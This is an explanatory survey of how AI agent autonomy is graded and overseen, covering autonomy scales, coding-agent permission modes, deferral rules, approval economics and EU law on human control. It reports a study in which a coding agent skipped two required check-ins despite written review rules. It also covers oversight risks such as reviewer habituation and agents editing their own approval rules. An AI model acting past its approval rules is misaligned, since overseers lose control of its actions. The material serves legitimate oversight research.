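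Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, includes that ability in a six-level scale. An agent at Level 2 can do well-defined parts of a task alone, and an agent at Level 3 can also decide when to hand control back to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents it studied at Mirsky's Level 2. They sent email, ran commands and managed files, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them, so their developers could not have moved them to Level 3 simply by choosing to. A fixed rule, such as the shop's $100 limit, works without this ability but covers only the cases its author foresaw.

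An agent also has to follow the level of autonomy that a developer chooses. Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) present Hedwig, a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in with its user, and compare it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They gave Claude Code written rules for a cautious developer and had it complete two small programming tasks with 11 write operations. Another model classified four of these as needing a check-in. Claude Code asked about two of the four and performed the other two without asking, although its rules required such changes to be reviewed. Hedwig, which enforces check-ins with software outside the model, asked about all four and about two others that did not need it.

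When a permissive developer needed no check-ins, Hedwig still checked in four times and Claude Code never did. The developers were simulated and there were few tasks, so the rates mean little. But the two missed check-ins show that an autonomy level set only by written instructions depends on the model following them.

Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure autonomy that depends on capability. In their *assisted evaluation*, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at Level 5. If not, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help in later rounds until the agent reaches the threshold. If the shop's agent pays every refund without asking and gets 90% of them right, it would be at Level 5 with a threshold of 85% but at a lower level with a threshold of 95%, even though its permissions are the same. The test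 measures how much help an agent needs, while the definition concerns how much user involvement its developers planned for. Both are worth knowing, but they can put the same agent at different levels.

The separation of autonomy from capability was also less new than Feng and colleagues suggest. They write that earlier frameworks linked powerful capabilities with higher levels of autonomy, and cite *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence. Morris and colleagues do say that better capabilities "unlock" higher levels of autonomy, but add that they don't determine which level people should use. They point out that a learner driver will need a car that can't drive itself, even when other cars can drive themselves everywhere.

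The scale by Morris and colleagues has six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. These names describe the AI's role, so "consultant" refers to the AI at Level 2 of this scale but to the user at Level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale. Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous AI to consult people when appropriate, whereas Feng and colleagues' Level 5 agent gives people no way to contribute.

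Other scales tie the level more closely to the system itself. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), the level rises as the user provides less input and the developers write less of the code. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) defines levels by scientific capabilities and gives an agent the level of its weakest area, so an agent at Level 3 for experiments and Level 2 for reasoning is at Level 2 overall. This rates ability cautiously but doesn't show whether a laboratory lets the agent run experiments unattended.

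### What the other scales measure

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation to agents in general. Its scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its *principal* (the person or people it acts for) dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. At A.2 the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time, much like the driver of a Level 2 car. At A.3 the system does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions.

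Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add three dimensions: how much the agent can affect its surroundings (*efficacy*), how complex its goals are, and how many kinds of task it can do. The Go-playing program AlphaGo and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo scores only 1 out of 5 for efficacy, because it can change only the game, while Claude scores 3 because it can operate other software. They note that an agent's profile of scores changes when developers add tools or deploy the system differently. Claude's A.3 is therefore only a starting point, since one user might approve every click and another might approve none.

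Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, consider the driving levels "AI-first" and propose a *Human Agency Scale* that starts from the person. Its numbers rise with human involvement:

- H1: the agent handles the task entirely alone.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
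- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

These definitions describe how much a task needs a person, not who has authority over it. An agent might be able to judge $5,000 refunds by itself, which makes the task H1, but the shop's owner could still insist on signing each one. The scale also mixes need with preference. Shao and colleagues report workers' answers about their own tasks as "desired" levels, but they asked how much collaboration would be needed to complete the task effectively. A worker who hates a task may still answer that it needs a person, knowing that the agent can't do it alone.

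In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned the scale into software settings. Each level sets when an agent may ask for help and which actions a person must authorise, making it a rule about authority, which it was not in the original scale. These settings let them compare levels on the same task, and they found that more human involvement did not always improve the result.

*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) treats authority in the most detail. It separates four powers: to execute a task, to break it into smaller tasks, to start a new task without being told, and to change the collaboration itself, such as who takes part or which constraints apply. Listing the power to start tasks separately restores a distinction from the 1978 scale that was missing from the 2000 wording.

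Hasan and colleagues treat autonomy as an assignment that depends on the task, its context and how the parties work together. Their example is a tool in which several AI agents help a person write and rank software requirements. The "developer" and "quality assurance" agents only offer suggestions while another agent writes the requirements. When the ranking begins, these two agents move up a level because each is now assigned to produce its own lists, although the agents themselves have not changed.

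The four powers are more useful than the five levels Hasan and colleagues build from them. An agent at their AL2 can only execute tasks, and at AL3 it gains two powers at once, breaking tasks down and starting them. Many coding agents break a task into steps but start nothing until somebody gives them a job, so they fall between the two levels. AL2 also corresponds to levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, so it combines acting only with a person's approval and acting unless a person vetoes. A team could avoid both problems by recording the four powers separately and stating for each action what happens if the person doesn't respond.

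All five scales run from work that a person leads to work that the AI runs. Their intermediate levels match only roughly. The table leaves out levels with no AI or no autonomy.

| Scale | Person leads | Equal partners | AI leads, person still takes part | AI runs the task | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L1 | L2 | L3, L4 | L5 | How much harm the agent could do |
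| Morris and colleagues | 1, 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Which actions need approval |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.1, A.2 | No such level | A.3, A.4 | A.5 | How the two divide a shared task |
| Shao and colleagues | H5, H4 | H3 | H2 | H1 | Who has decision authority |
| Hasan and colleagues | AL1, AL2 | No such level | AL3 | AL4 | The difference between approval and veto |

### A coding agent under three settings

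Suppose the shop's website charges some customers twice for delivery, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent reads the code, works out the cause, chooses a repair and edits the files. The developer could approve each action, approve a plan, or let the agent work without approval.

Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page in the Claude Code documentation, describes settings close to all three. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it investigates and writes a plan, which the developer can edit, reject or approve. It normally can't edit the code until the developer approves the plan. In auto mode, it works without routine prompts. The table gives the agent's level at each of the four stages, with numbers from the 2000 wording of the ten-level scale where that scale applies.

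| Stage | Approve each action | Approve a plan | Run freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High, though some commands need approval | High | High |
| Analysing it | High | High, but the plan can show the diagnosis | High |
| Selecting an action | Level 5 for most edits and commands | Level 5 for the plan, then level 7 for each step | Level 7 |
| Carrying it out | High | High | High |

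The settings differ almost entirely in one row. If the agent reads 40 files and then makes 12 edits, the developer answers 12 prompts about edits in the first setting, one about the plan in the second, and none in the third. In all three, the agent chooses which 40 files to read and interprets them, so a developer who reviews every edit could still approve a well-written fix to the wrong part of the program.

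Approving a plan gives the developer a chance to catch a wrong diagnosis before any code changes. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that the company Zup added a separate planning mode for this purpose because its agent used to start acting as soon as it received a request. However, a later step can be wrong even when the plan is sound. The second column assumes that the developer lets the agent carry out the plan without further prompts. In Claude Code, the developer can also approve the plan and still review each edit, which would bring the steps back to level 5.

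The developer therefore decides on the plan and on how closely to supervise what follows at the same time. A permission prompt for a single command can also include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode, so a developer thinking about one command may give away authority over the rest of the session.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that limits this power more carefully. By default, agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but need approval for changes anywhere else in the user's home directory. Without this restriction, an agent could rewrite its own configuration, including the rules about when it must ask for approval. In Hasan and colleagues' terms, the agent has the power to execute tasks but needs permission to change the collaboration.

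In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in the developer's place and can block them, for example if they go beyond the request. From the developer's side this is level 7, because the agent acts and then reports, but it doesn't quite fit the ten-level scale because another machine has a veto. By late 2026, sessions in a terminal or code editor usually started in auto mode. Anthropic warns that the mode doesn't guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

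The user roles are hard to apply to the same agent. A developer who approves each action has one of the two controls that Feng and colleagues require at Level 1, but not the other, because the agent plans the work. An agent that runs freely is not strictly at Level 5 either, because the developer can switch its mode during a session.

### What strains the older scales

The air traffic controller in the paper by Parasuraman and colleagues could compare a computer's proposed turn with a radar display. With a coding agent, a single model often interprets the problem, gathers the facts, recommends a repair and makes it. If it misinterprets the double charge at the start, the diagnosis, plan and summary may agree with each other and still be wrong. The developer needs evidence that doesn't come through the model, such as the customers' receipts.

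Levels of autonomy also change too quickly to record in a design document. Hedwig decides before each action whether to ask the developer, using a statistical model that it updates after each of the developer's decisions. If the developer approves five changes to one file, Hedwig becomes less likely to ask about that file again, while refusals make it more likely to ask. Shukla and colleagues designed it this way because developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent. However, a developer who approves changes without reading them could train the agent to stop asking. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which may reduce this risk, but the test with simulated developers could not show whether it does.

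The options an agent never mentions also shape the choice, which is a harder problem for the older scales. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent how to spend less on refunds, and it offers three ways to reject more claims. The owner picks one freely and has full decision authority. But if most refunds are for kettles that arrive cracked, better packaging might have saved more, and the agent didn't suggest it. This resembles level 3 on the 2000 scale, where the computer narrows the options to a few, but that level suggests there is a full list to compare with the short one, and an open question has no such list.

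*From Prompts to Context* (2026) distinguishes AI as a tool, which supports limited parts of a task without substantially shaping it, from AI as a partner, which takes an active part in shaping the task. By that standard, the owner's agent is closer to a partner, even though it can't spend money. An agent with little power to act can still have a large influence on how a problem is framed, and a scale based on permission to act doesn't measure that influence.

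The four-stage model still shows which parts of the work the agent does and which of those a person can check. In the coding example, it shows that permission prompts cover the selection of actions but not most of the reading and analysis. It needs two changes for language models. An agent goes through the stages many times in one task, so a profile has to state which action or setting it describes. The model also needs an earlier stage for defining the problem, which the 2000 model takes as given.

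Wu and colleagues divide human involvement into clarification of what the agent should do, feedback on its results, and control over its actions. Permission prompts provide only control. A clarifying question, such as whether the owner wants fewer refunds or fewer broken kettles, could correct the framing before the agent has gathered anything. Claude Code's auto mode encourages the model to keep working without such questions unless the request or its instructions depend on them, so a developer who turns off the prompts may also lose some chances to correct the framing.

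## Formal rules for when a machine should act, ask or hand over

When an agent asks its user a question, it takes up the user's time but may prevent a mistake. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) showed how to weigh these against each other. His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

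### Thresholds for acting and asking

Suppose a customer writes to the shop that a kettle arrived cracked. The shop's agent estimates the probability p that the customer wants a refund rather than, say, a replacement. It can issue the refund at once, do nothing and leave the message for the clerk, or ask the customer. Horvitz gives each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1 that measures how good it is for the user. The values here are invented.

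| | Customer wants a refund | Customer wants something else |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 1 | 0 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Agent asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- Paying: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- Doing nothing: p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.6p
- Asking: p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.8 = 0.8 + 0.1p

If the agent could not ask, it should pay when p > 1 − 0.6p, or p > 0.625. In general, the threshold is the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. Here the harm is 1 and the benefit is 0.6, so the threshold is 1 / 1.6 = 0.625.

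If the agent can also ask, two thresholds replace this one. The agent should leave the message alone when p is below 0.29, ask when p is between 0.29 and 0.89, and pay when p is above 0.89.

The thresholds change with the circumstances. If the customer is in a hurry and both utilities for asking fall by 0.2, the agent should ask only between 0.57 and 0.67. If they fall by 0.3, it should never ask. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds, and so control how much the program did unprompted. It also waited longer before offering help with a long email, because users wanted time to read it first.

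Developers now apply the same reasoning to language models. In *Value of Information* (2026), a model estimates how much the answer to a possible question would improve the outcome and asks only if the gain exceeds the burden on the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) also considers that several agents may compete for one person's attention. In its case study, an agent has four suppliers and must choose the cheapest one that can meet a deadline it has not been given. It can search the documents for the deadline, work on other parts of the task, or ask. A script that always returned the right deadline stood in for the person, so the study could not show what happens when people answer carelessly.

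### Learning to defer

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent keeps the decision when it asks a question but hands it to somebody else when it *defers*. The simplest rule is to defer whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, object that this ignores how good the other decision-maker is. If a model is unsure about a rare kind of melanoma but the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the model should make the diagnosis anyway. In their alternative, which they called *learning to defer*, the system learns from past cases both what to answer and which cases to pass on.

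Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the quantity that the system should minimise as:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here x is the information the model receives about a case, y is the correct answer, h(x) is the model's answer and m is the person's. The deferral rule r(x) equals 0 if the model decides and 1 if the person does. Each 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over all cases. L is therefore the share of cases in which whoever decides gives the wrong answer.

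The best rule is for the model to defer when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a refund, it should decide when the clerk is right about 60% of such refunds and defer when the clerk is right about 80%. A designer can add a cost for the clerk's time, and the model then defers only if the clerk's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than that cost.

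L is hard to minimise directly because a count of errors changes in jumps as the model changes. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth function that treats "defer" as one more possible answer and rewards the model for choosing it in cases the person got right. They prove that, for a sufficiently flexible model, minimising this function leads to the same best rule as minimising L.

Learning both tasks together also lets a limited model concentrate on cases the person finds hard. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of ten categories perfectly and guessed on the rest. Their system got 70.1% right, against 62.3% for a method that estimated the model's and the expert's confidence separately. But pairing a model with a less biased expert can still increase bias. In a test on offensive tweets, the model's rate of wrongly flagging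 tweets was 23 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets, while the gap for a simulated expert was 3 points. When the confidence method divided the tweets between them, the gap grew to 45 points.

These rules assume that a person's accuracy on a given kind of case is fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. A model that is 78% sure a scan is healthy should defer to such a radiologist at eight o'clock but perhaps not at eleven. The paper's deferral rule uses the expert's recent record, and it outperformed the standard method in tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted. In real use, the system could update that record only from deferred cases that somebody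 later checked.

Learning to defer also gives the model authority over which cases go to the person. The person has full authority over those cases and none over the others. The shop's $100 spending limit also divides cases, but a manager can read that rule and change it.

### Language models that hand over decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether language models defer sensibly without special training. Eight models predicted outcomes such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it to a person. If the loss from a wrong action is four times the loss from escalating, a model that is right with probability p has an expected loss of 4 × (1 − p) if it acts and 1 if it escalates, so it should escalate when p is below 75%.

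This assumes that the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies junior AI agents that can escalate to a senior one. It subtracts the senior's error rate from the threshold, so a less reliable reviewer should get fewer cases. With the same costs and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%.

The models' own thresholds for escalating varied widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for the case at hand, to separate its threshold from its estimate of its own accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at 91%. Without this information, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. All eight are now well behind the strongest models, so the exact thresholds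 matter less than how much they vary. A company that replaces one model with another may unintentionally change how many decisions reach a person.

Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly almost every time after further training on worked examples, even on a kind of data absent from its training. But when the researchers withheld the stated accuracy, the model made up figures and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned to apply the rule to a given accuracy figure, which is easier than predicting when it is likely to be wrong.

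That second ability can matter more than overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% accuracy, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at identifying its own mistakes.

The reviewers' time is limited as well. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model a language model whose deferred questions join a queue for experts. It should defer only when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the burden of the review plus the delay to everything else in the queue, so the same answer may go to an expert when the queue is short and straight to the user when it is long. The system also learns whether an answer was right only if it defers. If it overestimates its accuracy on a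 type of question early on, it may stop deferring those questions and never correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it assume the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far. They also assume that experts never err, which removes the problem Mou and colleagues set out to solve.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that handing over is most useful before an agent commits to a course of action, because a person who takes over later inherits whatever the agent has already done. The decision can also go to another machine. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a system for classifying medical text, the "expert" is another language model.

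### Automating, assisting or delegating

Learning to defer is based on the assumption that a person's accuracy doesn't depend on what the machine shows them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) instead assume that people may think and work differently under each arrangement a designer can choose. The designer can automate a case, delegate it to a person, or delegate it and show the person the AI's prediction.

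Their model applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The AI estimates the probability that the statement is true, and they correct this estimate so that, for example, 70% of statements rated 0.7 are true. If the corrected estimate is x, an AI that decides alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x decides correctly. The designer should automate the decision when the AI is more likely than the person to be right, and delegate it to the person when V(x) is higher.

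The best design depends on how people respond:

- People who combined the AI's prediction with their own knowledge perfectly would never do worse than the AI, so the designer would never automate.
- If people give the prediction too little weight, the AI should decide the cases it is confident about.
- If people stop making an effort once they see a confident prediction, it may be better to blur the prediction or hide it.

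Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x) in July 2024. They paid 1,501 Americans to judge 30 statements each, with a probability from GPT-4o on the screen and permission to search the web. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved accuracy. When it gave one below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it. Agarwal and colleagues used this curve to forecast the accuracy of several designs, and in September they tested five of them on new participants. They calculated the accuracy of full automation from the AI's predictions.

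| Who decides | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, with the prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People, with a rough prediction at one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI, in every case | | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without the prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |

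Dividing the cases helped, but showing people the prediction in the cases left to them added almost nothing. The forecasts were good, which is rare for this kind of model. The largest error was for people working without the prediction, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people, which the model doesn't account for.

Participants did make less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. This did too little harm to justify hiding the prediction. Overconfidence was a bigger problem, as 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's excessive faith in their own judgment would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting their distrust of the AI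 by only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the reverse, so the best design for amateurs may be wrong for professionals. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse the separate mistake of treating the AI's advice as independent when it rests on the same evidence as the person's own judgment. A clerk and an agent who have both read the same misleading complaint will agree, and the clerk may wrongly take this as confirmation.

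In 2026 Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which was right 86.4% of the time alone. The best division of cases would reach 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. If people kept all decision authority and saw the model's prediction for every statement, accuracy on this task would be 83.0%, which is 3.7 percentage points below the best division. That gap is a forecast that assumes people would respond to the newer model as they did to GPT-4o. The gap would shrink if they learned to trust the newer model more.

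### When approving every action pays

Many agents ask a person to approve each action, whatever their confidence. Whether this is worth the trouble depends on four numbers: the share of actions that are harmful errors (e), the share of those errors that the reviewer catches (c), the loss from each error (L) and the cost of each review (r). Without review, the expected loss per action is e × L. With review, it is e × (1 − c) × L, plus r. Approval therefore pays if:

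e × c × L > r

Suppose an agent makes one error in 1,000 actions, and each error costs $5,000. A clerk earning $30 an hour takes about a minute to review an action, so each review costs $0.50. Reviewing 1,000 actions costs $500 and gives the clerk one chance, on average, to prevent a $5,000 loss. Review saves money only if the clerk catches more than 10% of the errors.

The test is harder to pass for small sums. The clerk described earlier reviewed 1,000 refunds, 40 of them mistaken, and caught 15% of the mistakes. If a mistaken refund loses its full amount, each review of a $60 refund saves $0.36 on average and costs $0.50. Review by this clerk pays only for refunds above about $83, which is fairly close to the shop's $100 spending limit.

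The formula leaves out the cost of wrong refusals. If the reviewer refuses a share f of sound actions and each wrong refusal costs k, requiring approval saves money only if e × c × L exceeds r + (1 − e) × f × k. The same clerk refused 24 of 960 sound refunds, or 2.5%. At that rate, and at $10 per wrong refusal, the break-even catch rate in the $5,000 example rises from 10% to 15%.

The formula also assumes that c stays the same however many prompts the reviewer gets. Suppose c starts near 60% and falls by 0.05 percentage points with each daily prompt, so it is 35% at 500 prompts and 10% at 1,000. At 1,000 prompts the review just breaks even. At 500 it saves $625 a day, and the reviewer catches more errors in total, because 35% of the errors in 500 actions is more than 10% of the errors in 1,000. Each extra prompt costs fifty cents and reduces the attention the reviewer gives to the others.

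These numbers are invented, but there is evidence for the pattern. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who reviewed code by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. Some of the rise in approvals may be justified trust, but the fall in comments suggests that they were also checking less. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that safety peaks when the agent escalates only some of its actions. Users can also stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without prompts, which makes the catch rate zero whatever the designer assumed.

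If every action carries the same risk and c is constant, the formula's best policy is to review either everything or nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that reviewing only some actions can still be better, because an unreviewed error may spread through later actions that nobody reviews either. The harm per action then rises as the agent gets more freedom. In the paper's example, the initial harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review, which would normally rule out reviewing anything, yet the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The rate of spread in the example is assumed, not measured.

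The hardest of the four numbers to estimate is usually c. If the agent makes one error per 1,000 actions, a clerk would have to review about 20,000 actions to encounter 20 errors, and somebody else would have to find the ones the clerk missed. The shop could estimate c faster by planting known mistakes among the agent's requests and counting how many the clerk rejects.

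## What philosophers and lawmakers mean by meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control* is a standard for who is responsible for mistakes when people and machines share decisions. It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and diplomats wanted people rather than computers to control decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle but had no detailed account of what it required of a weapon or its users.

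*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, based on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while somebody needs help in the street fails the first requirement, because he sees the reason to go out but can't act on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second requirement, because those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply both requirements to the people and the machine together.

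### Tracking and tracing

Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant to the situation and to the facts that bear on them. It must be a system that would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different, so good results alone are not enough. One of their illustrations is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A refund agent that pays whenever a message contains the word "cracked" has the same fault. It would do well while customers were honest, but it would also pay a customer who lied about the damage.

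The reasons need not be those of the person at the controls. A self-driving car should follow traffic law even if its passenger wants to speed. Designers can also make tracking easier by simplifying the surroundings, for instance by giving automated cars their own lanes so they never meet cyclists.

Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also realise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, which leaves a *responsibility gap*.

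A person can become responsible well before the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for choosing to drink.

### The approver who clicks through

Suppose the shop's clerk approves every proposal from the refund agent within two seconds. We can test for tracking by changing one fact, so that the photograph shows an undamaged kettle. The clerk will approve a refusal if the agent detects the change and a refund if it doesn't. The clerk makes no difference to the outcome, so the arrangement tracks the shop's reasons exactly as well as the agent would alone. Awkwardly, a good enough agent would pass this test with a clerk who reads nothing, because the tracking condition applies to the whole system and doesn't require every person in it to contribute.

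The clerk matters more for tracing. Suppose the developer knows the agent overlooks refunds more than 90 days old and expects the clerk to look for them. The clerk accepts the blame for wrong refunds but believes the agent checks the whole history. The shop then has a responsibility gap even though a person approves every payment. A manager could close the gap by telling the clerk about the 90-day limit. If the clerk then approves payments without checking for older refunds, the clerk is responsible, much like the driver who chose to drink. But if the manager also demands a decision every ten seconds, most of the responsibility moves to the manager.

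### Objections to the two conditions

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. The shop's owner may want fewer refunds in cases where the customer has a stronger claim under consumer law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that deciding whose reasons count requires moral judgment, and that people who agree on the condition may disagree about whether a particular system meets it. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later tried to make tracking specific enough to design for, using the example of cars that can switch between human and automated driving. Engineers could work from such a specification, but someone would still have to decide whose reasons take priority.

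Bad people can also meet both conditions. A commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, has meaningful control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven grant this. They consider control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good, and such a commander is clearly culpable. This reply seems right to me in substance, since a standard of control that only good people could meet would be useless for assigning blame.

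A harder dispute is over when people must exercise control. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch can keep enough control even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control before launch, but doubt that following a procedure gives commanders enough understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before each use, including whether the weapon can operate within the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

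The conditions also don't specify how to measure whether they are met. A system must respond to reasons often enough, and how often depends on the setting. A care robot, for example, should be more responsive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. That standard is sensible, but an inspector couldn't enforce it. The shop could partly check the conditions by planting mistakes among the agent's proposals to measure what the clerk adds to tracking, and by asking the clerk to list the agent's known weaknesses to test for tracing.

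### Credit scores and Article 22

European data protection law uses a simpler test, based on whether a person took part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

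A company might try to avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to somebody else. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

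The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank, lacking the information, generally couldn't. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour.

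In the four-stage model, a score belongs to analysis, the stage before anybody selects an action. The bank's staff had decision authority, but the Court still treated the score as the decision. The judgment therefore comes close to a test of effective control, though an imperfect one. If staff refuse 980 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants, they may have followed the score without reading the files, or they may have read every file and found the score justified 980 times. Approval rates in usage records of AI agents are ambiguous in the same way.

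The Court gave no percentage for "strongly". The case also involved a scoring company and a separate lender, so it is less clear how the judgment applies when an employee approves recommendations from the employer's own AI.

### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) mainly regulates design. It requires developers to build *high-risk* AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

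Article 14 also mentions automation bias, and requires a design that lets overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, because a clerk can know about automation bias and still approve the output without checking it. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

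These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same date for the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The new date for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery is 2 August 2028.

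### Appropriate judgment over the use of force

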